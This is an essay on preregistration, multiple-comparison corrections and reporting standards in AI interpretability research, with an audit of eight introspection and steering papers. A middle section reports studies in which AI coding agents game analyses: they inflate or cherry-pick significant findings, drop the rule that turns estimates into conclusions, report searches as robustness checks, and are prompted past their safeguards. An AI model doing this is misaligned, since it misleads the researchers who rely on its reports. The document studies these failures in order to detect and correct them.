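| Statistic | Difference between the two detection rates on the 500 concepts, with a 95% interval from resampling concepts |
| Supported | The whole interval lies above 5 percentage points |
| Failed | The whole interval lies below 5 points |
| Unresolved | The interval includes 5 points |
| Control | If the same injections shift "yes" on matched control questions by at least half as much, in logits, the researchers will call the result a general push towards "yes" |

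The final test needs no correction for the 75 configurations, because the researchers run only one of them on the 500 new concepts. If the true detection rates are 12% for concepts and 2% for random vectors, the plan has nearly a 90% chance of ending in "supported". If both rates are 2%, it will almost certainly end in "failed".

Researchers should register the analysis code along with the written plan, after trying the code on simulated data, because the two can disagree. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, reports that the frozen code for one test required 90% accuracy where the registration said 50%, a mismatch discovered only after the first run. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, guarded against this in one experiment by writing a second program from the registered text alone. The two programs had to reach the same verdicts on artificial data before either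 read a real result.

### When the model is already available

John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes a hidden search easier, so recording the plan is more necessary. Horton and colleagues are still partly right, because cheap experiments also let other researchers test the result on new concepts.

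Disclosure is the simplest protection against private testing. Vaccaro's template has a field for how many prompts and models the researchers tried and whether the results shaped their hypotheses. Readers can't verify the answer, but an honest one gives them the size of the search. Researchers also use the template to confirm that they have not begun collecting data. A false confirmation would be misconduct, whereas leaving out a pilot run is easy to excuse.

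Hofman and colleagues suggest that researchers could save each preregistration form as a dated commit (a recorded change) in their code repository. This takes almost no effort and preserves the order of later changes. But Git, the usual software for this, takes the date from the researcher's own computer, and researchers can rewrite the history before publishing it. An outside registry such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework (OSF) supplies a date that the researcher can't alter. That date shows when the plan existed, but someone could have run the experiment before then.

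A researcher could also register many plans and mention only the one that succeeded. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and that OSF makes every registration public after a set period.

Testing on new concepts offers better protection than any date, because a configuration that passed by luck on the old concepts will usually fail on the new ones. The researcher must not have seen the new concepts, so someone else should hold the list. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the list (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file) proves that the list stayed the same, but not that nobody had already tried the concepts on it. Another option is to draw the concepts from a large dictionary, using a random seed taken from a public lottery held after registration.

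Li and Sreedhar did something similar with training runs. They trained 18 models with random seeds reserved for replication and registered two predictions about the models. They have not looked at the results and plan to score the predictions once. Outsiders have to take their word that they haven't looked, because Li and Sreedhar hold the models.

Reserving data does not entirely remove the need for trust. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the form she designed with Hofman and colleagues, Jessica Hullman calls preregistration "still an honor system" and warns against treating it as a stamp of good science.

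### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose a way to make private testing impossible. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it with a description of which future models qualify, and run the main analysis on the first one released. The description can name model families and set limits on price, benchmark scores or the share of invalid answers. It must be clear enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies.

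They tested the idea on their two labeling tasks, in which any effect is false by construction. Across 20 models and 11 configurations, they took every case where a configuration produced a false effect on one model and checked whether the effect recurred on the next model released. It did not recur in 17 of 23 cases for peer reviews and 32 of 44 for food diaries. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of false effects when they chose the configuration strategically, for example by taking the one with the largest effect on the latest model. When they added real effects to the diary data, those effects appeared on the next model about as often as in a repeat on the same model.

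They also registered their own study on AsPredicted on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced a false effect on GPT 5.4, the model released just before registration, and only one of them did so on Grok 4.20. (The registration had omitted GPT 5.4 from its list of earlier models. Starting from GPT 5.3 instead, none of five false effects carried over.)

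In the diary task, 27% of false effects carried over to the next model, but 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration produced a false effect anyway. A false effect on one model therefore barely predicted one on the next, as we would expect if most of them were luck. New diaries might have exposed them just as well as a new model. In the review task, 26% carried over, compared with a general rate of 12%. A new model can't protect against a bias that it shares with the old one, and four of these six cases came from asking about ten reviews at once, which produced false effects in three successive models.

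Waiting for a new model is also less convenient for injection experiments. The median wait for a researcher registering on a random day would have been about ten days, but that figure includes commercial models from four companies. Outside researchers can't add vectors to the activations of most of these models, so they would have to wait for an open one. They would need to register the search procedure, because layer 37 and strength 4 mean something different in each model. If their claim is about Gemma3-27B, a result from its successor can't confirm it. They could still wait for a new grader by saving Gemma's answers and registering that the next eligible grading model will score them. This would prevent them from tuning the grading prompt to the model that produces the final result.

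### Papers that report their failed predictions

Several AI papers from 2026 publish their registered predictions along with the outcomes. Li and Sreedhar's record is the most complete. They trained small language models and predicted when a model would learn a grammatical rule, such as using "she" after a girl's name, and then lose it. Of 42 predictions, 22 passed and 12 failed. They left the other eight unscored because a measurement or intervention had not met conditions set in advance. They had also named seven results that would refute a claim, and two of these occurred.

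Researchers could abuse an "unscored" category to hide failures, but Li and Sreedhar once used it to discard a result that agreed with their prediction, because an edit to the training text had damaged unrelated abilities. They had also predicted that a control would break down under the strongest edit. It never did, and they counted the prediction as a failure even though the result helped them.

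Shalev Merin, who studied whether language models compute intermediate results before answering arithmetic questions, labels every analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or decided afterwards. The list shows how successive registrations can make a test easier to pass. The first study required a margin of 0.15 and found 0.118. The second, registered after that result, lowered the requirement to 0.025, and word problems then passed. A reader who saw only the second registration would see a success without knowing that the requirement had been lowered after a failure.

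In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) used registration to confirm a pattern found by exploring. Chen studied a test in which a language model reads an explanation of a sparse autoencoder direction and judges whether marked words in a text fit the explanation. While exploring the data, Chen found a rule that scored 0.905 by counting marked words and ignoring the explanation (0.5 is guessing). Chen then registered the rule unchanged and tried it on 500 new directions, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. The exploratory score was hardly inflated. Chen could not find enough new data to repeat the test on a second model, Gemma, and still labels the Gemma result as exploratory. In another registered test, Chen did not show that the same kind of flaw changes how directions rank against each other.

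| Study | Place of registration | Outcome | Can outsiders check the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | AsPredicted | 6 of 7 false effects did not carry over | Yes |
| Li and Sreedhar | Frozen version in their own code repository | 22 passed, 12 failed, 8 unscored | Only by trusting the repository's history |
| Shalev Merin | Commits made before each run | Mixed, with several tests "unclear" | Only by trusting the commit dates |
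| Chen | File that Chen plans to release with the code | Main rule confirmed; several others "not shown" or "not resolved" | Not yet |

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) also separate registered from exploratory results in *From Plato to Aristotle*, their study of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Registered tests confirmed their main predictions in the simplified models for which they had proved them, but results from trained networks contradicted several.

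Publishing 12 failures makes Li and Sreedhar's 22 successes more credible, even without independent proof of when the predictions were written, because researchers who wrote them after seeing the results would have little reason to invent so many wrong ones. But depositing the same file in a registry would have established the date with almost no effort.

### Does preregistration reduce false findings?

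Medicine has a long record of registering trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials funded by the US heart institute. They found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later, after registration became standard. Other things also changed, including the treatments available for comparison, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

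In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. This removes the journal's incentive to prefer positive findings, which ordinary preregistration leaves in place. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that in psychology the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 registered reports, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary articles. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

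The evidence for preregistration without that agreement is weaker. Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. But one of the sources cited for this, *Preregistration in Practice* (2024) by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, found neither difference when it compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies did have larger samples and were more likely to include a power analysis.

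One reason may be that researchers often depart from their plans. In *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (2023), van den Akker and colleagues compared 459 registrations with the resulting articles. More than half of the studies left out a registered hypothesis, and more than half added a new one. Van den Akker's team did not find enough evidence that the added hypotheses were more likely to have statistically significant results, so many of these changes may have been careless rather than self-serving. Hofman and colleagues accept changes that researchers report openly, but point out that this works only if reviewers compare the article with the plan.

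Workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, also tried registered reports in 2020 and 2021, accepting papers before the experiments were run. The format takes more work than a registry because it needs reviewers at an early stage, but they can find flaws that a registry would only record. A reviewer might have caught the difference in prompt length that weakened Lederman and Mahowald's evidence for direct access.

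### The objection from weak theory

Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a statistical test can teach us little about a theory that doesn't clearly imply the prediction, and that registering the prediction doesn't improve the theory. Research on introspection in language models is open to this objection. No accepted theory predicts where detection should peak, so a researcher who registers "layer 30" and turns out to be right may just have guessed well.

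The objection doesn't apply to every claim. Researchers don't need a theory of introspection to test whether a model reports concepts more often than random vectors, and choosing the analysis after seeing the results would still distort the answer. Much interpretability work is also exploratory and has no hypothesis to register, as a student in Hofman and colleagues' study realized about his own earlier work on transformers. Such work can proceed without registration as long as researchers present it as exploratory.

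Registration can also show that a theory is weak. Li and Sreedhar proposed that a rule survives training when examples supporting it outnumber examples of a competing pattern. They registered two predictions about how the ratio of these two counts would rank the rules, and both failed. Afterwards, they found that a simpler way of counting gave a ratio below one only for the two rules that had collapsed. Without the registration, they could have presented this second count as their original prediction. They report both failures and will test the new version on training runs they have not yet examined.

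## Reporting every analysis, including those run by AI agents

A registration records which analyses the researchers planned to run. To judge the result, readers also need to know which analyses the researchers ran and the results of each, including any that failed.

| What to publish for a sweep | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Trials, successes, sham injections and false alarms in every configuration | Calculate intervals, and compare the best score with the best that guessing would reach |
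| Garbled, off-topic and empty answers in every configuration | Recalculate each rate with and without the coherence filter |
| The rule that picked the reported configuration | Apply the same rule to shuffled data |
| Every raw answer, with its concept, configuration and random seed | Rerun the permutation test, or grade the answers again |
| Crashed runs, pilots and abandoned prompts | See how much of the search lies outside the grid |

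A colored map of layers and strengths can't replace the counts, because readers can't recover them from the colors or tell whether a dark cell stands for 50 answers or for the 10 that passed a filter. Publishing the raw answers takes little storage. At 100 words each, the 61,575 answers in Lederman and Mahowald's sweep on Qwen would take up about 40 megabytes.

### Analyzing the same answers in many ways

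Even when every answer is published, researchers can reasonably calculate a success rate from the answers in more than one way. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed running every reasonable combination of analysis choices and reporting all the results, so that readers can see whether a conclusion depends on which combination the researchers chose.

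*Specification Curve Analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) adds a graph and a significance test. A specification is one complete way of analyzing the data. Researchers list the specifications that are sensible tests of the hypothesis, statistically valid and not redundant. A specification could drop garbled answers or count them as failures, but it could not count denials as detections. They then sort the estimates from lowest to highest and plot them as a curve, with a panel underneath that marks the choices behind each estimate. If the curve is flat and well above zero, the choices matter little. If it rises steeply at one end, a few specifications produce the large effects, and the panel shows what they have in common.

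Miao and colleagues built such a curve from their AI agents' analyses of immigration and support for the welfare state. After they removed faulty analyses, 71% of the remaining 4,392 gave a negative estimate. The estimates depended most on how the agents measured immigration. They tended to be negative when the agents used the number of immigrants already living in a country and positive when they used the number of new arrivals.

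These 4,392 estimates all come from the same survey, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffle the labels, run every specification on the same shuffled data, and summarize the whole curve in one number, such as the median estimate or the count of significant results in the predicted direction. They repeat this many times to see how often chance produces a curve as strong as the real one. The procedure resembles the maximum-statistic test, but a high median supports a claim about the typical analysis rather than only the claim that some analysis works.

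### An example with twelve analyses

Suppose researchers have fixed the layer and strength. They test 200 concepts with three prompts, using one real and one sham injection per concept under each prompt. In each condition, half of the answers are garbled, and none of these counts as a detection. The researchers can use a lenient or a strict grader, and count garbled answers as failures or drop them. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses. Each entry in the table is the detection rate for real injections minus the rate for shams, in percentage points.

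| Prompt and grader | Garbled answers count as failures | Garbled answers dropped |
|---|---|---|
| A, lenient | 12 − 4 = +8 | 24 − 8 = **+16** |
| A, strict | 8 − 3 = +5 | 16 − 6 = +10 |
| B, lenient | 8 − 6 = +2 | 16 − 12 = +4 |
| B, strict | 5 − 4 = +1 | 10 − 8 = +2 |
| C, lenient | 7 − 8 = −1 | 14 − 16 = −2 |
| C, strict | 5 − 4 = +1 | 10 − 8 = +2 |

A paper that included only the best analysis would report that the model detects 24% of real injections and 8% of shams, with a p-value of about 0.002. Across all analyses, the median difference is 2 percentage points. A typical analysis with that difference, 10% against 8%, has a p-value of about 0.6.

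The researchers test the whole curve by randomly swapping the real and sham labels within each pair, using the same swaps in all twelve analyses. If the answers under different prompts are unrelated, the best shuffled difference reaches 16 points in about 1% of shuffles, and the median reaches 2 points in about 20%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the best result, but the data give no good evidence that the model detects injections under a typical analysis. In the table, all four analyses with prompt A are significant on their own and none of the other eight is, so the model seems to detect injections when asked with prompt A.

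The researchers should choose the summary number before they see the curve. Four significant results out of twelve would be much rarer in the shuffles than a median of 2 points, so a researcher who chose afterwards could make the same curve look like strong or weak evidence.

### Can poor analyses hide a real effect?

Prompts B and C may be bad prompts. If they were poorly worded, the median reflects the wording as much as the model's abilities. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) make this objection in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warning against treating analyses as interchangeable when some are better than others. A skeptic could hide any effect by adding useless analyses. If five analyses each find a 16-point effect, the median is 16, but adding six that find nothing lowers it to zero.

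Researchers can exclude poor analyses, provided their reasons are unrelated to the result. They could ask the model factual questions about the instructions, such as how often the researcher injects a thought, and drop any prompt under which it usually answers wrongly. If B and C fail this check, the researchers can leave them out of the curve and say so. If the model understands all three prompts equally well, B and C belong in the curve, and the claim has to be about prompt A. Testing prompt A again on new concepts would then be more useful than arguing over the median. The maximum-statistic test is also much less vulnerable to dilution, because adding useless analyses only slowly raises the best score expected by chance.

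### When an AI agent chooses the analysis

An AI agent that writes and runs its own code can try dozens of analyses in minutes, and its user may read only the final report. Miao and colleagues logged every step their agents took, so they could see how the agents arrived at opposing conclusions. The agents worked in ten rounds and designed each new round's analyses after seeing the earlier results. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs obtained nearly the same estimates. The gap between their estimates grew over the later rounds, and grew again when the agents chose what to report. On immigration, the final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analyzed the same survey.

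Assigned beliefs seem to have less influence on newer models. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues had used, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

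Telling an agent to find a particular result can have a much larger effect. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the immigration question. Telling the agents that the researcher held anti-immigration views changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. When the prompt asked for results supporting the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. The agent did this mainly by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. Publishing every estimate would not have exposed the problem unless readers also knew that rule.

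According to Miao and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026) found that explicit prompts could get around the agents' safeguards and make them inflate estimates, while ordinary prompts, or prompts that merely favored one direction, caused only modest shifts. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a prompt that sounds proper but asks an agent to try "alternative defensible approaches" and select the one closest to the published result. The agent would then report a search for that result as a robustness check.

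### Giving agents data with no signal

One can test how easily an agent produces false findings by giving it data in which there is nothing to find. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 published datasets, each paired with a yes-or-no question, such as whether soccer players with darker skin get more red cards. The researchers shuffled every column separately, which destroys all relationships between the variables. An agent running GPT-5.2-Codex analyzed each dataset 100 times shuffled and 100 times with the real values, answering from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). In both sets of runs, the researchers also made changes that should not matter, such as renaming the columns or stating beforehand that the answer was probably yes.

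They accepted a "yes" only if the agent's average answer on the real data was significantly above 50 and its answers overlapped little with those on the shuffled data. Five of the 11 datasets passed both checks and five failed both, although single runs had produced a "yes" for all 11. On shuffled data, the agent usually gave the right answer, with averages between 7 and 32. Most of its mistakes came from misreading p-values or relying on the most favorable of several tests. In one run, it obtained p-values of 0.78 and 0.87 but still gave a score of 80 to the claim that having children reduces extramarital affairs.

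The remaining dataset, on class sizes and school performance, passed the first check and failed the second. Rewolinski and colleagues take this to mean that the agent's "yes" may not be based on the data. But its answers averaged 56 on the real data and 17 on the shuffled data, so it did respond to the difference. The overlap between the two sets of answers seems to come from the agent's inconsistency on the real data, where its answers had a standard deviation of 20 points. The first check tests only how consistently the agent says yes, so running the agent more often makes the check more precise but adds no information about schools.

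Gunsilius and colleagues got much worse results when they instead asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". The data came from simulated trials of an employment program that had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97 of 99 trials. The rates for GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were 88%, 74% and 54%.

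If the 18 measurements were independent, testing each one once and reporting any significant result would give a false finding about 60% of the time. This simple search could therefore explain the rate for Opus, but Luna's rate probably required a search through subgroups or models as well. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the chosen analyses on new data from trials with no effect, they got significant results about 5% of the time, as expected from sound analyses. A reviewer who checked only the reported analysis would therefore have found little wrong with it.

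### Correcting for what the agent searched

The agents in this experiment often corrected for multiple testing, but they always returned an uncorrected p-value for the headline finding. Their corrections were also unreliable, because they counted only the tests they happened to run. On random subsets of data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol counted from 6 to 194 tests. The set of tests it corrected for therefore depended on the data it was given.

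Gunsilius and colleagues instead estimate how strongly the agent's choice depends on the result. They draw many smaller samples from the data, run the agent's chosen analysis on each, and sort the samples by whether the p-value is at least as low as the original one. They then run the agent afresh on samples from both groups and count how often it chooses the same analysis. The corrected p-value is

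corrected p = reported p × (rate of choosing this analysis when its p-value is that low / overall rate of choosing it)

If the agent would have chosen the same analysis whatever the result, the ratio is 1 and the p-value stays the same. For GPT-6-Luna in the simulated trials, the median ratio was 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.002 into 0.038. The correction lowered the rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. But when the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test found an effect in only 49.5% of trials, while a test of employment chosen in advance would have found it in 78.8%.

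In the simulated trials without an effect, the method took up to 640 further runs of the agent per finding. In 19 of the 99 trials, none of those runs chose the original analysis again, so there was no estimate. One finding from the minimum-wage data took 3,000 runs. The method also assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the data, so it can't correct for someone who reads the agent's report, changes the prompt and tries again.

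Miao and colleagues propose a less resource-intensive measure, the m-value, which shows how unusual a result is among those from analyses that agents consider reasonable. It is twice the share of the agents' analyses with a result at least as extreme in the same direction. Of 897 analyses by human teams in the immigration study, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random picks among the agents' analyses. Selective reporting may explain part of this excess, but mistakes by the human teams could also have contributed, because Miao and colleagues apparently screened only the agents' analyses for major errors.

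An m-value doesn't measure the evidence for an effect. In the example with twelve analyses, the best result has an m-value of 2 × 1/12, or 0.17, even though chance rarely produces a result that good. If all twelve analyses shared a flaw, such as a grader that favors real injections, an analysis in the middle of the curve would still have a reassuringly high m-value. Gunsilius and colleagues add that the m-value depends on which beliefs the researchers assign to the agents that supply the comparison.

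### What to record when an agent runs a sweep

An agent's plan is a poor guide to what it runs. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code's written plans implied about 20 analyses on average, but it ran about 53. If an agent runs a concept-injection study, the software serving the model should therefore automatically log every prompt, injection and answer, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's summary. The researchers should publish this log with their full instructions to the agent and the number of agents they started, because each extra agent adds another chance of a false finding.

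Researchers can also test the agent's whole search for false positives. For a claim that the model identifies injected concepts, they would shuffle the concept labels in the saved answers, give the agent the same instructions, and let it choose its own configurations, filters and statistics. Repeating this with 100 different shuffles shows how often the agent reports the capacity when the labels carry no information. If it reports the capacity in 50 of the shuffles, its report on the real labels is very weak evidence, however low the p-value.

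## How recent AI papers measure up: an audit

The tables below cover eight AI papers from 2025 and 2026, all of which sweep layers, strengths or prompts. Five are included because they study whether models notice injections, and three because they steer models over many layers for other purposes. Since the papers were not chosen at random, we can't estimate from them how common a given safeguard is in AI research. Kriegeskorte and his colleagues, by contrast, could say how common double dipping was in brain imaging because they checked 134 fMRI papers for it.

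### Where the reported setting came from

| Paper | Size of the search | Basis for the reported setting | New data for the final measurement? | Settings shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Four strengths at evenly spaced layers (number not stated) in each model | Highest success rate in each model | Mostly new words, in one later experiment | Every layer |
| Lederman and Mahowald | 75 settings on Qwen, 72 on Llama | All layers in the main results; later, the region with the largest gap to a control | No | All for Qwen; weaker strengths for Llama in an appendix |
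| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Layers and strengths (number not stated) | Highest introspection rate | Only for a trained vector | Every layer tested |
| Nelwan and Wicaksono | 4,960 sets of three layers | Best on the test questions and, separately, best on other questions | Yes | Summaries |
| Wu, Zhao and Chen | 15 settings in each of five models | Best on three quarters of the concepts | Yes, the remaining quarter | Curves by layer and strength |
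| *Latent Introspection* | 24 prompts | Layers taken from earlier work; several prompts reported | No | All 24 prompts |
| Hahami and colleagues | Every third layer at six strengths in each of six models | Highest accuracy, sometimes with the average | No | Best and average |
| Leckie and colleagues | 73 layers across five models | None; results reported for all layers | New lists, same prompt | Every layer tested |

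Most of these papers plot every layer they tested, so readers can see how far the best one stands out. Lindsey also labels his first examples "intentionally cherry-picked" and explains that he picked the prompts and strengths but not the model's answers. Fewer papers test the chosen setting on data that wasn't used to choose it.

Lindsey has more evidence of this kind than his headline result suggests. After finding the best layer for Claude Opus 4.1, he tested that layer at strength 2 on five other lists of 50 words: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Only five of these 250 words (cameras, mirrors, peace, phones and trees) had been in the original sweep. The model had some successes in every category and did best on abstract nouns. Lindsey presents this as a comparison of categories, but it also shows that the effect was not limited to the words used to choose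 the setting. He also got 18% with a reworded prompt, which is further reassurance, although that result comes from 50 trials and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 10% to 31%.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* trained a constant vector that, when added to Gemma's activations, makes the model report injections more readily. It used 400 concepts for training and held out 100 for testing, but then chose a layer by comparing results on the held-out concepts with the vector placed at various layers. The abstract gives the result for the best layer, 29, where detection rose by 74.7 percentage points.

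The 100 concepts were not used to train the vector, but they were used to choose the layer, so this 75-point gain is probably somewhat too high. Picking the best of Gemma's 62 layers would add less than 20 points on average, even if the true gain were the same at every layer, the layers' errors were independent, and the concepts differed from one another as much as possible. So training the vector clearly improved detection.

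The same paper uses cross-validation both correctly and incorrectly. To predict each concept's detection rate from its vector, it chose the regression's settings separately inside each fold, which prevents bias, and explained 44.4% of the variation. It also divided the concepts into well-detected and poorly detected ones, trying a range of cut-offs and keeping the one at which a classifier could best tell the two groups apart, a detection rate of 32%. The classifier's cross-validated accuracy at that cut-off was 75.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is slightly inflated because the cut-off was chosen to give a high score. But with 500 concepts, guessing would reach only about 56% at the best of even 100 independent cut-offs.

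How much a held-out test matters depends on what the researchers searched. When Nelwan and Wicaksono searched over sets of layers, choosing the set on separate questions lowered the result by less than a point on average. The drop was much larger when Wu, Zhao and Chen looked for the single neuron most selective for a concept. In the data they used to pick the neuron, its activity for that concept was about 6 standard deviations above its activity for others. In new data the gap was about 2, and for several concepts it was smaller than the gap for the pseudo-concepts used as a null. A model has many thousands of neurons, so chance can inflate the best result far more than it can in a choice among 32 layers with similar effects.

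Held-out data can't correct a selection rule that determines which kind of neuron a search finds. Wu, Zhao and Chen also looked for neurons that track the size of a number. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, the responses of the top ones all rose or fell steadily as the number increased. With a criterion that allowed for a peak in the middle, they found bell-shaped neurons, which respond most to intermediate numbers, in all 17 models. A researcher who used only the first criterion would have kept finding neurons with steadily rising or falling responses, however much new data they tested, and might have concluded that bell-shaped ones didn't exist.

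### Choosing a setting without looking at the outcome

Researchers can avoid selection bias without splitting their data if they choose the setting by a criterion unrelated to the result. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, used sparse autoencoders to study how two models represent 26 emotions. In each model, they chose the layer where replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction harmed the model's text predictions least, which was layer 9 in Gemma and layer 7 in Llama. This criterion did not involve emotion, so it could not favor a layer because its emotion results happened to look good. However, the layer an autoencoder reconstructs best may not be the one that represents emotion most clearly. The paper gives results for other layers in supplementary tables.

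Even a large search can be harmless if it doesn't select for the capacity being claimed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* ran 500 trials of an automatic search over 14 weights to remove Gemma's tendency to refuse requests, scoring each combination by how the model answered 30 harmful requests. It then measured how often the modified model detected injections. The search didn't use detection to score combinations, so the rise in detection can't come from picking the luckiest of 500.

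*Latent Introspection* took its injection layers, the middle third of the model, from earlier work on where models process concepts. It searched over 24 prompts and reports all of them. The abstract gives 1.05 bits of information about the injected concept, measured under the prompt that correctly described the intervention. The text also gives 1.66 bits, labeled as the maximum over the 24 prompts. However, the paper measured that maximum at layer 62 of 64, close to where the information peaks, so the choice of layer also raises it. The model's final layers, which determine its answer, carried less information.

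Later findings can also weaken the justification for a selection criterion. Lederman and Mahowald ran their timing experiment at settings where Qwen reported its own injections more often than it attributed injections to another model. That gap later turned out to depend largely on prompt length. The timing results still describe what happens at those settings, but there is now less reason to think introspection is most genuine there.

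### Nulls, corrections and units

| Paper | Null model or control | Correction for the search | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Trials without an injection; random vectors; unrelated questions | Not stated | Trial |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Trials without an injection; questions about another model and about false experiences | Not stated | Answer; layer in the regressions |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Trials without an injection; random directions; training on random preferences | Not stated | Concept |
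| Nelwan and Wicaksono | Fixed sets of layers; layers borrowed from another question | Benjamini–Hochberg over 24 comparisons | Question |
| Wu, Zhao and Chen | Random directions; pseudo-concepts | Held-out concepts make one unnecessary | Concept |
| *Latent Introspection* | Noise of matched length; control questions; filler text | Not stated for the maximum | Whole framings and documents, for a correlation |
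| Hahami and colleagues | Guessing, with the injection moved through every position | Not stated | Not stated |
| Leckie and colleagues | Random direction of matched length | Benjamini–Hochberg in comparisons across layers | Animal named |

All eight papers have some kind of null or control, and several have more than one. None describes repeating its whole search on a null model and comparing the best score from each search, and none mentions preregistration in describing its methods.

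In several cases, a correction could not have changed the conclusion. Leckie and colleagues asked models to list animals and steered them towards or away from switching between categories, such as from farm animals to sea animals. They report p-values below 0.0001 at each model's most effective layers. A Bonferroni correction for 73 layers and two steering directions would require p below 0.00034, so these results would pass.

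The paper's tests seem to count every animal in a list as a separate observation, although the animals in one list depend on each other. This doesn't undermine the main result. Steering Gemma-2-9B at layer 26 raised its rate of switching from 29% to 70%, and a difference that large would have a p-value below one in ten million even if each of the 100 lists counted as a single yes-or-no observation.

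Lederman and Mahowald ran separate tests at every layer and report no correction for multiple comparisons. When they put the concept's name into the conversation before the question, correct identification at layer 35 rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. Each condition had 4,105 trials at that layer, five per concept. Even if those were equivalent to only 500 independent trials per condition, the difference would be nearly eight standard errors.

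Other results in the same paper are more fragile. The paper compared injections that stopped at the end of the prompt with injections that continued through the answer, testing 15 layers on two scores. With 30 tests at the 5% level, one or two false positives would be normal. The difference in mentions of the concept at layer 45 (p = 0.026) would not remain significant after correction for multiple tests, and some small differences in detection might not either. Losing a few of those small detection differences would not weaken the paper's conclusion, which rests on the drop in mentions at layers 50 to 90, where p is below 0.001 at every layer.

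Choosing the wrong unit of analysis can distort a p-value much more than leaving out a correction. *Latent Introspection* reports a correlation of 0.68 between detection and identification across 24 prompts. An ordinary test that treated the prompts as independent would give a p-value of about 0.0003. But the prompts combine only four descriptions of the intervention with six background documents, so many share most of their text. The paper therefore shuffled whole descriptions and whole documents, and obtained p = 0.007, which is still significant but more than 20 times as high.

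Wu, Wang and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, but their unit of analysis may be wrong. They compressed the model's features for 9,215 English words into a three-dimensional map, using each word's emotion category as a guide, and did the same for 6,780 Chinese words. They report that the dimensions correlated with how pleasant and how arousing people find the words (p < 0.001 after a Bonferroni correction), and conclude that these two properties underlie the models' representation of emotion.

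With 9,215 words, however, a correlation of only 0.05 has a p-value below 0.00001. The software draws words from the same category together, and pleasantness differs mainly between categories, so the map contains closer to 26 independent observations than 9,215. If the software had put the 26 clusters in arbitrary places, the correlation between a dimension of the map and pleasantness would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2. An arbitrary map would therefore usually pass the test. Shuffling the ratings among whole categories would give a suitable null distribution. The paper also reports that the features predict people's ratings of words directly, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the map.

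### Comparisons on unequal terms

Some comparisons in these papers favor one side in ways that correcting for multiple testing would not fix. Lindsey concludes that a model's final training is key to introspection because none of the base models he tested had a net score above zero. The net score is the share of injected trials on which the model reports a thought and names the right word, minus the share of control trials on which it reports any thought at all. Suppose a base model reports a thought on 60% of injected trials and 40% of controls, and names the right word on 15% of injected trials. Its net score is −25 points, even though the injection raised its rate of reporting a thought by 20 points.

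This problem hardly affects Anthropic's publicly available Claude models, because they gave no false alarms. For base models, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides better evidence through a like-for-like comparison of detections and false alarms, and that comparison supports Lindsey's conclusion.

Having few control trials can also weaken a comparison. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested whether removing the tendency to refuse improves detection in four more models. Each setting had 500 trials with an injection but only ten without. If the paper counted a detection whenever "yes" scored higher than "no", one more or one fewer false alarm would change the false-alarm rate by ten percentage points. The smallest reported peak improvement, 14.6 points for OLMo, is not much larger, and OLMo's average improvement at strength 2 was negligible. Different results on a few control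 trials couldn't explain Gemma's peak improvement of 58.2 points.

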